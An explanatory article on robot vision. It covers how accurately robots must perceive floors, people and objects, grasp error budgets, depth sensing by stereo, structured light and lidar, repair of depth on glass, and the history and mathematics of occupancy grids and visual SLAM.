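# Computer vision for general-purpose robots: what robots need to see, what they could see at different times, and how progress was forecast

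## What a robot has to see, and how accurately

Robot vision is the part of computer vision that turns camera images and distance measurements into information a robot can act on, such as where the floor is clear or how far away a door handle is. It matters most for general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks in places that nobody has arranged for them, without engineers rebuilding them for each task. A welding arm in a car factory needs very little vision, because the same part arrives at the same spot every time and the arm repeats a programmed movement. In a home, objects move from day to day, and cameras and depth sensors supply most of the information about where they are.

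General-purpose robots were still mostly in the research stage in early 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots that only have to travel were already delivering food and carrying goods commercially. Robots were also doing manipulation (moving or changing objects by contact) in warehouses, where the operator can design the surroundings around the robot. Most household manipulation was still limited to the laboratory.

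A robot runs the same loop whatever the task. A camera delivers a stream of images, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A depth sensor adds a depth map, an image whose pixels record the distance to the surface at each point. Software estimates the state of the scene, chooses a movement and sends commands to the motors. The movement changes both the scene and the robot's view of it, and the next images start the loop again. In a modular system, separate programs for seeing, planning and moving pass explicit results to each other, such as the position of a glass in centimetres. A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements, without producing such explicit results along the way.

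The loop also determines what visual evidence the robot has to interpret. If a jug completely hides part of a glass, the robot cannot work out how to hold that part. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Visual Perception* that a stronger model may interpret the available images better, but cannot fully make up for evidence the camera never collected. Sometimes the robot has to move its camera or the jug to see what the task requires, which researchers call active perception.

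Neural networks now do most of the interpreting. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one on images, engineers feed in pictures with known answers (this is a mug, these pixels belong to it), measure how far the output is from the answer, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, without anyone writing rules for it, the early stages of the calculation typically respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to handles, rims or whole objects. The network tends to do best on images that resemble its training examples, and a good average score on those examples is a poor guide to where it will fail.

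### Fetching a glass

A robot needs several different kinds of seeing even to fetch a drinking glass from a kitchen it has never been in. The University of Minnesota's *Robust and Generalized Perception Towards Mainstreaming Domestic Robots* uses the larger example of making an omelette, which involves rigid pans, hinged cabinets, cloths that change shape, grains of salt and brittle eggs.

A robot first needs to see where the floor is free. In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) sent a wheeled robot into ten homes to pick up objects that people named in ordinary words and drop them somewhere else. They divided the floor into cells of 10 by 10 cm and ruled out everything within 20 cm of an obstacle, to leave room for the robot's body and turns. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a margin of 10 cm. With margins like these, an error of 2 or 3 cm in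 the position of a chair leg does not matter.

Because people move, a robot has to locate them quickly as well as accurately. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 cm in half a second, so a position measured to within 5 cm can be off by about 70 cm if the robot gets it half a second late.

The robot must also keep track of its own position, including the direction it faces. A heading error of one degree shifts where an object one metre away appears to be by 17 mm. That hardly matters on open floor, but it is enough to spoil a reach for a glass if the arm relies on the map alone. Liu and colleagues therefore used their map only to bring the robot near the object, then pointed its head camera at the object and measured again. In an earlier system, described in *The Robot Household Marathon Experiment* (2020), errors in the robot's estimated position and imprecise arm movements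 made it knock things over and bump into open drawers and doors while setting and clearing a table.

Finding the right cupboard either succeeds or fails, so its accuracy can't be measured in millimetres. A robot that goes one door too far to the left has failed completely, however well it has measured the door. An errand can fail at this stage, before the hand has done anything. In an error analysis of *UniLM-Nav* (2026), a method for the last stretch of the approach to an object, 61.0% of the failures came before that stretch: the robot did not find the object, did not find the place to put it, or chose a place of the right kind that its arm could not use, such as a cabinet surface too high to reach. The robot also has to stop in a suitable position, and Liu and colleagues had to balance standing close enough to reach the object against leaving the gripper room to move.

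In the cupboard, the glass stands among other glasses, perhaps behind a stack of bowls. The robot has to decide which object is meant and then mark its pixels, a step called segmentation. Glass makes this harder because much of the light in those pixels comes from whatever is behind it. OK-Robot completed 58.5% of its pick-and-drop tasks in homes as the researchers found them. The rate rose to 82.4% once they had tidied up, improved the wording of the requests and left out objects that were too large, or that were too translucent or slippery, as a drinking glass may be.

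Next, the robot needs the pose of the glass, which is its position and orientation in space, described by six numbers. Five are enough for a plain round glass, because turning it about its own axis changes nothing. A mug needs all six because of its handle. Tilt matters for both, because a glass 120 mm tall that leans by 5 degrees has its rim about 10 mm to one side of its base.

After a robot closes its fingers, it still has to find out whether it is holding anything. Wang, Li and colleagues instruct the model that plans their robot's steps not to treat the gripper's state alone as proof of a grasp. A camera can settle this by showing whether the object rises with the hand.

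| Stage | Visual task | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the room | Find free floor | About 10 cm, given a margin of 10 to 20 cm around obstacles |
| Sharing the room | Detect people and follow their movement | Tens of centimetres, but a delay well under half a second and almost no misses |
| Keeping track of position | Estimate the robot's place and heading | About 10 cm in the open; a few centimetres and a degree or two beside open doors |
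| Choosing the cupboard | Recognise the right one and judge whether the arm can reach the shelf | Right or wrong |
| Picking out the glass | Separate its pixels from those of its neighbours | The right object, with its outline correct to a few millimetres |
| Reaching for it | Measure distance and pose | 7.5 mm to either side for a 70 mm glass in an 85 mm gripper |
| Lifting it | Check that the glass moves with the hand | Yes or no, before the arm turns away |

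The floor margins come from the two systems above, and the figure for reaching follows from the size of the gripper. The other figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for a robot sized for a home.

### An error budget for the grip

A widely used type of two-finger gripper opens to 85 mm. Around a glass 70 mm across, that leaves 7.5 mm of clearance on each side if the hand is centred. If the hand is 8 mm off, a finger comes down on the rim.

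Several measurements decide where the hand arrives. Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, write them as a chain of coordinate changes:

gripper in the world = (camera in the world) × (object as seen from the camera) × (gripper relative to the object)

An error in any link moves the hand. Take some plausible sizes. The depth sensor is off by 3 mm, for reasons of optics and geometry. The calibration, which is the measured position of the camera relative to the arm, is off by another 3 mm. The arm misses its commanded position by 1 mm, and the software that estimates the pose of the glass is off by 5 mm. If these errors are independent they partly cancel, so they combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

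√(3² + 3² + 1² + 5²) = √44 ≈ 6.6 mm

If the combined error of 6.6 mm is the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on the right spot, the 7.5 mm clearance is 1.13 standard deviations. About 74% of attempts fall within that distance, and roughly one in four hits the glass. For 99% of attempts to avoid the glass, the clearance must equal 2.58 standard deviations, so the combined error has to come down to about 2.9 mm, and the depth sensor's error alone would take up all of that.

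The squares also show which improvements would help most. A perfect arm would raise success only from 74% to 75%, whereas a perfect pose estimate would raise it to about 91%. Switching to an easier object, a glass 60 mm wide, would raise success from 74% to 94% with everything else unchanged.

The assumed error sizes may be too small for a robot with a low-cost depth camera. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *PlaneHEC*, used one that they rated as accurate to roughly 10 mm for surfaces 0.3 to 0.8 metres away. With 10 mm of depth error in the budget, the combined error grows to 11.6 mm and success falls to about 48%. Their calibrations scattered by 3.35 mm after 30 views, while the other methods they list, several of them with far more precise sensors, scattered by 0.2 to 2 mm. Their arm could return to the same point within 0.05 mm, although returning to a point is easier than reaching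 a commanded one for the first time. The budget can also overstate the total error, because many pose estimators use the depth map as an input, and listing depth and pose separately then counts some of the same error twice.

*Real-Time, Highly Accurate Robotic Grasp Detection using Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applies the same reasoning to a gripper that opened to 27.5 mm and objects 10 to 20 mm wide, and concludes that the calibration had to be accurate to within 1 to 2 mm. *Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty* (2024) generalizes the method. A simulator finds which pose errors a particular grasp tolerates, and the probability of success is the share of the likely errors that fall inside that region. The calculation for the glass is the simplest case, with errors in a single direction and a symmetrical error curve. It ignores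 that depth errors lie along the camera's line of sight, and so matter less when the fingers close at right angles to it.

The same equipment gives different results on different tasks. In *DRHeC*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrated a camera two metres from a real arm, then ran 54 grasping trials and 54 trials of insertion into a hole. Grasping succeeded in 88.9% of trials. Insertion succeeded in 57.4%, a lower rate partly because any collision counted as a failure. *AffordSim* (2026), a simulated benchmark, shows the same pattern within single tasks. The better controllers picked objects up 90 to 100% of the time on most tasks, but hanging a mug on a rack succeeded in only 10 to 47% of runs and pouring in 26 to 68%.

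Crossing a room is one of the easier tasks. Rivière and Denain observe that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it tries to grasp a glass, and that travel involves no contact forces to manage. A robot 50 cm wide in an 80 cm doorway has 15 cm to spare on each side, twenty times the gripper's clearance around the glass.

All of this describes a robot that looks once, then moves. A robot that keeps looking as it moves can tolerate much less accurate initial measurements. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), experimenters deliberately added errors to the calibration of a robot handling LEGO bricks, and the robot made 12 attempts at each error size. Without visual feedback, its success rate dropped sharply when the error exceeded 0.8 mm. With a camera in the finger, the rate stayed at 100% up to 2.0 mm and fell at larger errors as the bricks became harder to see.

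Learned controllers loosen the accuracy requirement further. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected turning a key in a lock to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did it with cameras alone, after training on many demonstrations. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot was about five times slower than a person, and they found no demonstration of it working on other locks. The result shows that cameras can be enough for such precise work, but it gives little evidence of how the robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

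### How steps multiply

Fetching the glass takes perhaps ten steps, and all of them have to work. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the errand succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. That is about 60% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and about 90% if each succeeds 99% of the time. For the robot to bring back the glass 99 times in 100, each step would have to succeed about 999 times in 1,000.

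*BINDER* (2025) counts how many of 120 fetch-and-place trials succeeded at each stage. The robot reached the target area in 114, grasped the object in 102 and placed it properly in 94. Each stage succeeded in about nine in ten or more of the trials that got that far, but the losses compounded, and the overall success rate was 78%. Liu and colleagues also attributed a 2023 result to compounding inaccuracies in the components. Recognition, navigation and grasping all looked fairly mature as separate skills, yet the winner of a competition that combined them succeeded only 33% of the time.

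Success rates on multi-step tasks are often lower than they would be if each step succeeded or failed independently. Wang, Li and colleagues tested a controller that succeeded on 80% of single skills in a simulated kitchen, then gave it 20 tasks that required moving around and took 2 to 15 steps each. An independent 80% chance of success at each step would give an average success rate of 41%, but the robot achieved 19%. One reason is that a step can succeed by its own measure and still make the next one fail. For example, a robot can drive to the correct counter but stop where its arm cannot do the next job. Without changing the controller, the researchers added a check of the stopping place, corrections to the hand's position, guidance from demonstration videos and a visual record of what had already happened. The success rate on new scenes rose from 18% to 49%.

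A robot can complete long tasks much more reliably if it notices its failures and tries again. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time. Without retries, the robot completes ten steps in a row 60% of the time. If it sees every failure and gets one fresh attempt, a step fails only when both attempts do, one time in 400, and the robot completes all ten steps 97.5% of the time. Real gains may be smaller because a calibration error is the same on both attempts, so the robot may miss in the same way again, and because some failures, such as dropping a glass on the floor, can't be retried.

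### Benchmark accuracy and task success

Researchers evaluate computer vision mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with correct answers and a scoring rule. Under one common rule for pose, an estimate counts as correct if it displaces the points on a model of the object by an average of less than 10% of the object's diameter, meaning its greatest extent. A glass 70 mm wide and 120 mm tall has a diameter of 139 mm, so the rule allows an average displacement of nearly 14 mm. The gripper can tolerate only 7.5 mm, so a kitchen robot would break the glass if the estimate were 10 mm to one side, even though the benchmark would count that estimate as correct.

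*Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (Sarowar and Kim, 2026) measured how pose error affects grasping, using real photographs of 13 objects and simulated grasps. FoundationPose, a leading pose estimator, passed the 10% test on 99.7% of the test scenes, with a median position error of 4.4 mm. Grasps planned from its estimates succeeded in 79.1% of scenes. Vision caused only some of the failures. When the same planner received the true pose, it succeeded in 85.6%, and in 12.3% of scenes none of the candidate grasps worked. Pose error therefore lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points on average. The drop was much larger where the estimate was poor but still passed. In scenes with an error of 5 to 10% of the object's diameter, the success rate was 79.6%, compared with 98.4% with the true pose.

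Most of that loss could be recovered without a better estimator. Sarowar and Kim collected the errors FoundationPose had made on earlier images and used them to generate 16 plausible poses for each new scene. A planner that chose the grasp that performed best across all 16 succeeded in 85.9% of scenes, about the same as with the true pose. This method favors grasps that leave room for error, which a planner that treats a single estimated pose as exact does not take into account.

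How well a pose benchmark predicts grasping success also depends on how it measures error. Burde and colleagues simulated nearly 19 million grasps with nine grippers. Of the grasps that work when the pose is exactly right, 89.9% still worked with poses from FoundationPose and 59.4% with poses from an older estimator, MegaPose. Small errors were often harmless, but success fell steeply beyond a threshold, as expected if clearance is what matters. Errors in three-dimensional position predicted failure well. Errors measured in the flat image, which some benchmarks score, predicted it poorly, because an estimated pose can match the image and still place the object too near or too far away.

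But no single threshold would suit every robot. In *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?*, Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested five estimators that work from one ordinary colour image, using a two-finger gripper and a hand with flexible fingers that adapt to what they touch. Both could grasp boxes despite some pose error. The two-finger gripper sometimes failed on rounder household objects even when the pose was good, which suggests the gripper was the weak part. For irregularly shaped toys and tools, a smaller pose error did not reliably lead to a better grasp, and some estimates that scored better than average on standard measures still led to failed grasps.

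A robot that rarely misidentifies objects can still often fail at its task. *TiPToP* (2026) describes a modular system that moves objects on request, and traces the causes of 55 failures in 173 trials on a physical arm. Only 6 came from misidentifying or mislocating an object in the image, which are the errors an object-recognition benchmark would have caught. Another 13 came from wrong guesses about the shape of objects, often of sides the camera could not see, and 31 were missed or unstable grasps.

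Researchers still use benchmarks because testing real robots is slow and expensive. In a kitchen test, for example, someone has to reset the kitchen after every attempt, and no two attempts are quite alike. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* notes the expense, but also describes a long-standing problem with image benchmarks: researchers tune their methods to the test until the score becomes a worse guide to performance on new images. Simulated grasping on real photographs is a compromise with its own weaknesses. The photographs that Sarowar and Kim used came with no record of the objects' weight or slipperiness, so the mass and friction in their simulator are assumptions.

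## Measuring distance and shape

A robot can build a depth map by comparing images taken from two or more positions, or by sending out its own light and measuring what comes back. Both methods are decades old and now work well on most household surfaces, but glass and polished metal still cause problems.

### Distance from two images

Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side, a known distance apart. A nearby object appears further to the left in the right camera's image than in the left camera's, and the closer the object is, the bigger the shift.

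To measure the shift, software first corrects both images so that any point in the scene lies on the same row in each. For every pixel in the left image, it then searches the same row of the right image for the best match. The difference between the two column positions, in pixels, is the disparity, *d*.

Suppose a point lies *Z* metres ahead of the left camera and *X* metres to its right. A lens of focal length *f*, also in pixels, puts the point *fX/Z* pixels from the centre of the image. The right camera stands *B* metres further along, so there the point appears at *f(X − B)/Z*. Subtracting one from the other gives *d = fB/Z*, and therefore

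Z = fB/d

A small matching error δd then changes the distance by about

δZ ≈ Z²δd/(fB)

For a compact stereo camera with a focal length *f* of 700 pixels and a baseline *B* of 0.12 m, an object 1 m away has a disparity of 84 pixels, and one 5 m away has a disparity of 16.8 pixels. If the match is off by a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is about 3 mm at 1 m and about 7.4 cm at 5 m, which is 25 times as large.

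The gripper error budget above assumed a depth sensor error of 3 mm, which is too large for grasping the glass reliably. Moving the camera to half a metre away cuts the error to 0.7 mm, which is one reason to mount a camera on the robot's wrist. The camera cannot go too close, because matching programs often search only a limited range of disparities. If the program searches up to 192 pixels, this camera cannot measure anything nearer than 44 cm.

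Navigation is much easier. The error stays below 10 cm out to 5.8 m, and it shrinks as the robot approaches.

Placing the cameras further apart reduces the error in proportion, but it also hides more of what one camera sees from the other. Even at an ordinary spacing, the right camera could not see 8.5% of the measured points in the test images used in *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (Jiang, 2026), because they were blocked or outside its view.

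The formula also holds only if the software has found the right match to within a fraction of a pixel. On a blank wall every patch looks like its neighbours, and on a striped cloth several patches match equally well. A wrong match can put a surface metres from its true place. Semi-global matching, a widely used older method, scores every candidate shift for each pixel and adds a penalty where neighbouring pixels get different disparities. It then repeats the matching from the right image to the left and discards pixels where the two results disagree, which leaves holes in the depth map.

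Combining each pixel's position with its distance gives a point in space, and together these points form a point cloud. The cloud covers only the surfaces that face the camera, so software has to guess the shape of the back of a mug. The *TiPToP* system normally wraps the visible points in a shape with no hollows, which is quick but fills in the inner curve of a banana. It can instead use a neural network to generate the whole object, which takes about 10 seconds per object on one graphics card.

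### Sensors that send out light

A structured-light sensor replaces one camera of a stereo pair with a projector, which casts a known pattern of infrared dots or stripes. The sensor measures how far each part of the pattern has shifted in the remaining camera's image and calculates distance by triangulation, as in stereo. Some depth sensors keep both cameras and use the projector only to add texture to blank surfaces.

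A time-of-flight camera lights the whole scene and measures how long the light takes to return to each pixel. A lidar makes the same measurement with laser beams, usually sweeping them across the scene. Light takes 6.7 billionths of a second to travel a metre and back, so measuring distance to a millimetre requires resolving time differences of less than a hundredth of a billionth of a second. Lidar is much better than a small stereo camera at long range because timing errors do not grow with the square of the distance, as stereo errors do. However, a typical lidar error of a centimetre or two is too large for grasping a glass.

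| | Ordinary stereo | Structured light | Time-of-flight camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sunlight | Works | Sunlight drowns the pattern | Sunlight drowns the signal | Usually works |
| Clear glass | Often matches what lies behind | Holes or false distances | Holes or false distances | Beam often passes through |
| Shiny metal | Matches reflections, which move with the viewpoint | Pattern bounces away | Light returns by a longer route | Beam bounces away |
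| Blank wall | Little to match | Works | Works | Works |
| Thin objects | Often merge with the background | Can fall between dots | Mix with the background | Can fall between beams |

A false distance in a depth map can do more harm than a missing one. Path-planning software can treat missing distances as unknown space and keep the robot out of it, but if the map shows the distance to something behind a closed glass door, the doorway looks clear.

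### From the Stanford Cart to the Kinect

The Stanford Cart was one of the first robots to cross a cluttered space by stereo vision. Hans Moravec programmed it as a doctoral student and described it in his 1980 thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*. At each stop, the Cart's camera slid along a short track and took nine pictures, which gave 36 pairs to compare. The program located a few dozen distinctive points and planned a path round them. The Cart then drove about a metre and stopped for another 10 to 15 minutes of computing.

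In 1979 the Cart completed several courses of about 20 m, each in about five hours. Most of that time went on computation, and outdoors, shadows that moved during the long pauses confused the program. Moravec later based forecasts for robots on the growth of computing power.

Laser scanners let robots avoid the matching problem. By the late 1990s, a common type swept one beam across a half circle many times a second and measured distances to within a centimetre or two. That was accurate enough for driving indoors, but the scanner measured only a flat slice of the room, so one mounted at shin height would detect a table's legs but miss its top. In 2007 Velodyne began selling a 64-beam lidar that measured more than a million points a second and cost about $75,000.

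Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory released in November 2010 for $150, made dense indoor depth maps cheap. It projected a pattern of infrared dots and produced 30 depth maps a second, each 640 by 480 pixels. Khoshelham and Oude Elberink, in *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications* (2012), found random errors of a few millimetres at close range and about 4 cm at 5 m. Indoors, on matt surfaces, the measurements were accurate enough for a robot to steer by and for many grasps. The Kinect was of little use in sunlight and, like other optical depth sensors, had trouble with glass and shiny metal.

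### Learned stereo

Since the Kinect, much of the progress has come from software that estimates depth more accurately from ordinary pairs of images. *FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from the chip company Nvidia that was meant to work in new places without retraining.

The network first turns both images into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each small area. Some of these come from Depth Anything V2, a separate network trained to estimate depth from single images. The network then compares the two images' features at every candidate disparity and stores the scores in a three-dimensional block indexed by image row, image column and disparity. Further layers filter the block using information from a wide area, so the edges of a blank wall can help determine the distance to its middle. A weighted average of the candidates gives a first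 estimate of the disparity at each pixel, which the network corrects in 32 small steps. The training data included a million computer-generated image pairs, for which the true distances are known exactly.

The main test was Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes with precisely measured depth. Without having trained on these scenes, FoundationStereo had a disparity error of more than two pixels at 1.1% of pixels, compared with 7.5% for the best rival. But it was slow, taking 0.7 seconds per pair of images on a data-centre chip, long enough for someone to walk about a metre.

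In *Fast-FoundationStereo*, Wen, Dewan and Birchfield (2025) cut the time on a desktop graphics card from 496 to 49 milliseconds, or to 21 with further optimisation. They trained smaller networks to reproduce the outputs of parts of the large network, searched for the best combination, and removed connections that contributed little. The share of bad pixels on Middlebury rose to 2.2%, compared with 7.8% for the best earlier fast method, even when trained on the same data.

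Later methods have outperformed FoundationStereo on some tests. *PromptStereo* (2026) had fewer bad pixels on images taken by a mobile device on a robot arm (2.8% against 3.7%), but more on the standard Middlebury images (2.2% against 1.2%). *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) takes 66 milliseconds per image pair and doesn't use a single-image depth network. In November, *TRUST-Stereo* (Sohrabipour, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported a time of about 50 milliseconds, with 6.8% bad pixels on Middlebury. That is about as fast as Fast-FoundationStereo's standard version but less accurate, according to the two papers' own figures.

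These scores are only a rough guide to whether a robot can grasp an object. A pixel counts as good even if its error is just under the two-pixel limit, but with the example camera above, a two-pixel error at 1 m puts the measured distance off by 24 mm, about three times the gripper's clearance around the glass.

### One camera or two

A network can also estimate depth from a single image, using cues such as perspective and the usual sizes of objects. Scale is hard to determine because a small cup nearby and a large one farther away can produce the same image.

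Jiang compared both approaches in October 2026 on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer common in robots, using ten Middlebury scenes with distances of 1.3 to 7.6 m. Jiang works for Nodar, which sells stereo systems, but released the code and the results for each scene.

| Method | Cameras | Average depth error | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-FoundationStereo, most accurate setting | 2 | 0.33% | 758 ms |
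| Fast-FoundationStereo, fastest setting | 2 | 0.64% | 68 ms |
| ESS, a small Nvidia network | 2 | 0.70% | 9 ms |
| Semi-global matching, half resolution | 2 | 0.73%, on 85% of pixels | 25 ms |
| Depth Pro | 1 | 12.0% | 803 ms |
| Depth Anything 3 | 1 | 12.3% | 33 ms |
| MoGe-2, with the true scale supplied | 1 | 3.8% | 212 ms |

At 3 m, an error of 0.33% is 1 cm and an error of 12% is 36 cm. Supplying the true scale helped the single-image methods a great deal, but even then the best placed 27% of pixels more than 5% from their true distance. The remaining error was mostly smooth distortion, such as a floor with the wrong tilt. Higher resolution improved stereo but did not help the single-image methods overall.

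The table also shows that a model that is fast on a desktop graphics card can be slow on a robot. At its most accurate setting, the fast version of FoundationStereo took three quarters of a second on the robot's computer. ESS took less than a hundredth of a second with about twice the error, which would suit many robots better. The stereo errors would probably be larger on a compact robot camera, since Middlebury's images come from high-resolution cameras in carefully measured positions.

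### Glass and shiny metal

Single-image networks are useful for repairing depth maps, because they can often judge the shape of a glass from its outline and highlights. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *UA-Depth*, combine that shape with the scale from a depth camera. In the basic version, the program takes the pixels where the camera has a reading and finds the scale *s* and shift *t* that minimise

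Σ (s × estimated depth + t − measured depth)²

The program fills the holes with the rescaled estimate and then refines the whole map. False readings on glass can distort the fit, so a version for mixed cameras and scenes gives less weight to readings that disagree with the rest. The program also outputs an uncertainty for each pixel, which a grasp planner can use to avoid relying on doubtful points. Cao and colleagues found that this improved the average quality of planned grasps.

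Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, tested a similar repair on a real robot. They trained a network called LingBot-Depth on about 10 million colour images, each paired with a depth map. During training they hid 60 to 90% of each depth map, starting with the places where the camera had failed, and the network had to reconstruct the full map from the colour image and the remaining depth. They then had a robot arm with a many-fingered hand try to grasp four difficult objects, making 20 attempts per object with the camera's own depth and another 20 with the repaired version.

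When the robot used repaired depth instead of the camera's own, its successful grasps in 20 attempts rose from 13 to 17 for a steel cup, from 12 to 16 for a transparent cup and from 9 to 16 for a toy car. It never grasped a transparent storage box with the original depth, but succeeded 10 times in 20 with the repaired depth. For either cup alone, a difference of four grasps in 20 could easily be chance. Over the first three objects together, success rose from 57% to 82%, which is unlikely to be chance. Even with repaired depth, the robot failed to grasp the transparent cup in one of every five attempts, which is too often for use in a kitchen.

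Other tests on transparent objects gave both better and worse results. *TransGraspNet* (2026), a system built for transparent laboratory ware, succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts in simple scenes and 43 of 50 in hard ones. *MG-Grasp* (2026), which uses only colour images and was not designed for glass, succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts in its main test and 11 of 20 on transparent objects. The two systems were tested with different robots, objects and scenes, so the gap does not show which method is better, but it suggests that designing for one class of object helps.

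Stereo has also improved on transparent and mirror-like surfaces. Booster is a benchmark of indoor scenes with many such objects. Wen and colleagues report that eight older methods had disparity errors above two pixels at 17 to 34% of Booster's pixels, compared with 5.2% for FoundationStereo and 6.6% for its fast version. *PromptStereo* reduced the share to 3.7%. TiPToP uses FoundationStereo partly because it gave cleaner depth on these surfaces than the stereo camera's own software.

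### Where depth is now good enough

Depth sensing has for years been accurate enough to find free floor indoors. The main exceptions are surfaces the sensor misses altogether. In recordings by Tan and colleagues, two commercial depth cameras recorded no depth for large areas of glass walls, windows and mirrors, and one of them produced almost no depth in an aquarium tunnel. LingBot-Depth filled these areas with plausible depth values, but there was no exact measurement to check them against.

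For ordinary matt objects within arm's reach, a good stereo camera can now measure the visible surface to within a few millimetres. That is accurate enough for most grasps with some clearance, but to fit parts together the robot must also keep correcting its movement.

Distance measurements are less accurate at the edges of objects than the averages suggest, and a robot's fingers often have to go there. Jiang measured edges separately and found that Fast-FoundationStereo's error there was about 2.5%, or 2.5 cm at 1 m, compared with an average of 0.33% over the whole image. Many methods also produce points that hang in empty space between an object and its background. These made up 17 to 46% of edge points for the single-image methods and 2 to 9% for learned stereo. Semi-global matching at full resolution had only 1%, but it left more than half the edge pixels blank. Edge pixels were only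 1.7% of the total, so these errors have little effect on an average score.

Fast movement also makes depth hard to sense. According to *Towards Ultrafast Depth Sensing Via Active Event-based Stereo Vision* (2026), neither ordinary depth cameras nor lidar give reliable depth in high-speed scenes, so researchers lack accurate depth measurements to test new sensors against.

Good depth measurements in a published test also do not guarantee good ones on a particular robot. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose AI models steer a robot arm using a three-dimensional view of the scene. On a mobile robot in a real room, the depth readings were so sparse and noisy that the team showed the models plain camera images instead.

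## Knowing where the robot is and where it can go

A depth map covers only what is in front of the camera at one moment. To cross a home, a robot has to combine many depth maps into a map of the building, which requires knowing where it was when it took each one. But it usually needs a map to work out where it is. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) solves both problems together, improving the map and the position estimate a little with each new reading.

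### A map made of probabilities

Many robots use an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into cells, often 5 cm across, and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid.

The program updates many cells from one distance reading. If a laser beam travels 3 m and hits a chair leg, the cells along its path are probably empty and the cell at its end is probably occupied. The beam carries no information about the cells behind the leg, so the program leaves them unchanged.

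Single readings are often wrong, so the program adds up evidence. It stores each probability *p* as log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and higher probabilities have positive values. If every cell starts at 50%, each new reading needs only an addition:

new L = old L + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here *q* is the probability that the cell is occupied, given only the new reading. Suppose a cell starts at 50% and three independent readings each give 70%. Each reading adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to the log-odds, for a total of 2.54. Converting back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−2.54), or about 93%. A fourth reading that gives 30% subtracts 0.847 and lowers the probability to 84%.

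Adding the log-odds is correct only if the errors in the readings are independent. If a parked robot's sonar keeps glancing off the same corner, it repeats the same error, and after 20 repeats the map shows something false as almost certain. Programs also cap the log-odds. Otherwise, if someone moved a chair out of a cell with 100 "occupied" readings, the cell would need 100 "free" readings just to get back to 50%.

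To plan a route, the program treats cells above a chosen probability of being occupied as solid, widens them by the robot's radius, and searches the remaining cells for a short path. It replans as the map changes.

### Finding position from images

A robot can estimate its own movement by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip on rugs. Visual SLAM uses the camera instead. The program picks a few hundred distinctive points in an image, such as the corners of picture frames, and finds the same points in the next image. It then looks for the camera movement that best explains how they shifted, by minimising

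Σ (observed image position − predicted image position)²

The example camera from the stereo calculation has a focal length of 700 pixels. Turning it by one degree shifts points near the middle of the image by about 12 pixels, whatever their distance. Moving it 1 cm sideways shifts a point 1 m away by 7 pixels and a point 5 m away by 1.4 pixels. This difference lets the program distinguish a turn from a sideways movement. The program discards points that don't fit the camera movement that matches most of the others, such as points on a person walking past. As with distance, a single camera leaves the scale of the movement uncertain, so most robots add a second camera or a motion sensor.

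Each estimate is slightly off, and the errors build up into drift. If a robot makes 100 heading estimates with independent errors of 0.1 degrees, its heading will typically end up wrong by about 1 degree. Every further 10 m puts it another 17 cm to one side of where it should be.

More tracking cannot remove drift, but the program can correct it when the robot recognises a place it has seen before, a step called loop closing. The program stores compact descriptions of earlier images and compares each new image with them. Suppose the robot drives 40 m around a flat and recognises that it is back at the front door, but its estimated position is 60 cm from the door on the map. The program treats the 60 cm as the total error, spreads the correction along the whole route, at about 1.5 cm per metre, and redraws the map to match.

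A false match can do more damage than the drift it was meant to correct. Two hotel corridors with the same carpet and doors may look identical, and a program that mistakes one for the other will put both in the same place on the map. Most programs therefore accept a match only if a single camera position can account for all the matched points.

### From office corridors to vacuum cleaners

Robots that made their own maps came out of laboratories in the mid-1990s. Moravec (2000), whose group devised occupancy grids in the 1980s, writes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the best could sometimes navigate office hallways for days before getting confused. Customers wanted robots that could work for six months without failing, and turned down machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, drove over someone's foot or fell down the stairs.

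Much of the trouble came from coarse, flat grid maps, where different places looked alike and small obstacles went unrecorded. Moravec (2003) reports in *Robots, After All* that a laser scanner from the German company Sick, costing about $5,000, had greatly improved such maps. They still covered only a flat slice of the room, so Moravec used stereo cameras to build a three-dimensional grid with about a thousand times as much data. On a 2003 computer, the program could keep up with a robot moving at about 60 cm per second, a slow walk.

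The technique reached homes in robot vacuum cleaners. iRobot's first Roomba, introduced in 2002, had no map and changed direction when it bumped into things. In 2010 Neato began selling a model for about $400 that mapped each room with a small spinning laser and cleaned it in straight rows. The Roomba 980 of 2015 cost about $900 and used a camera and visual SLAM. In 2003 Moravec had expected mapping systems to reach consumer prices within ten years. Neato's did so in seven, although it made a flat laser map rather than the three-dimensional kind Moravec was developing.

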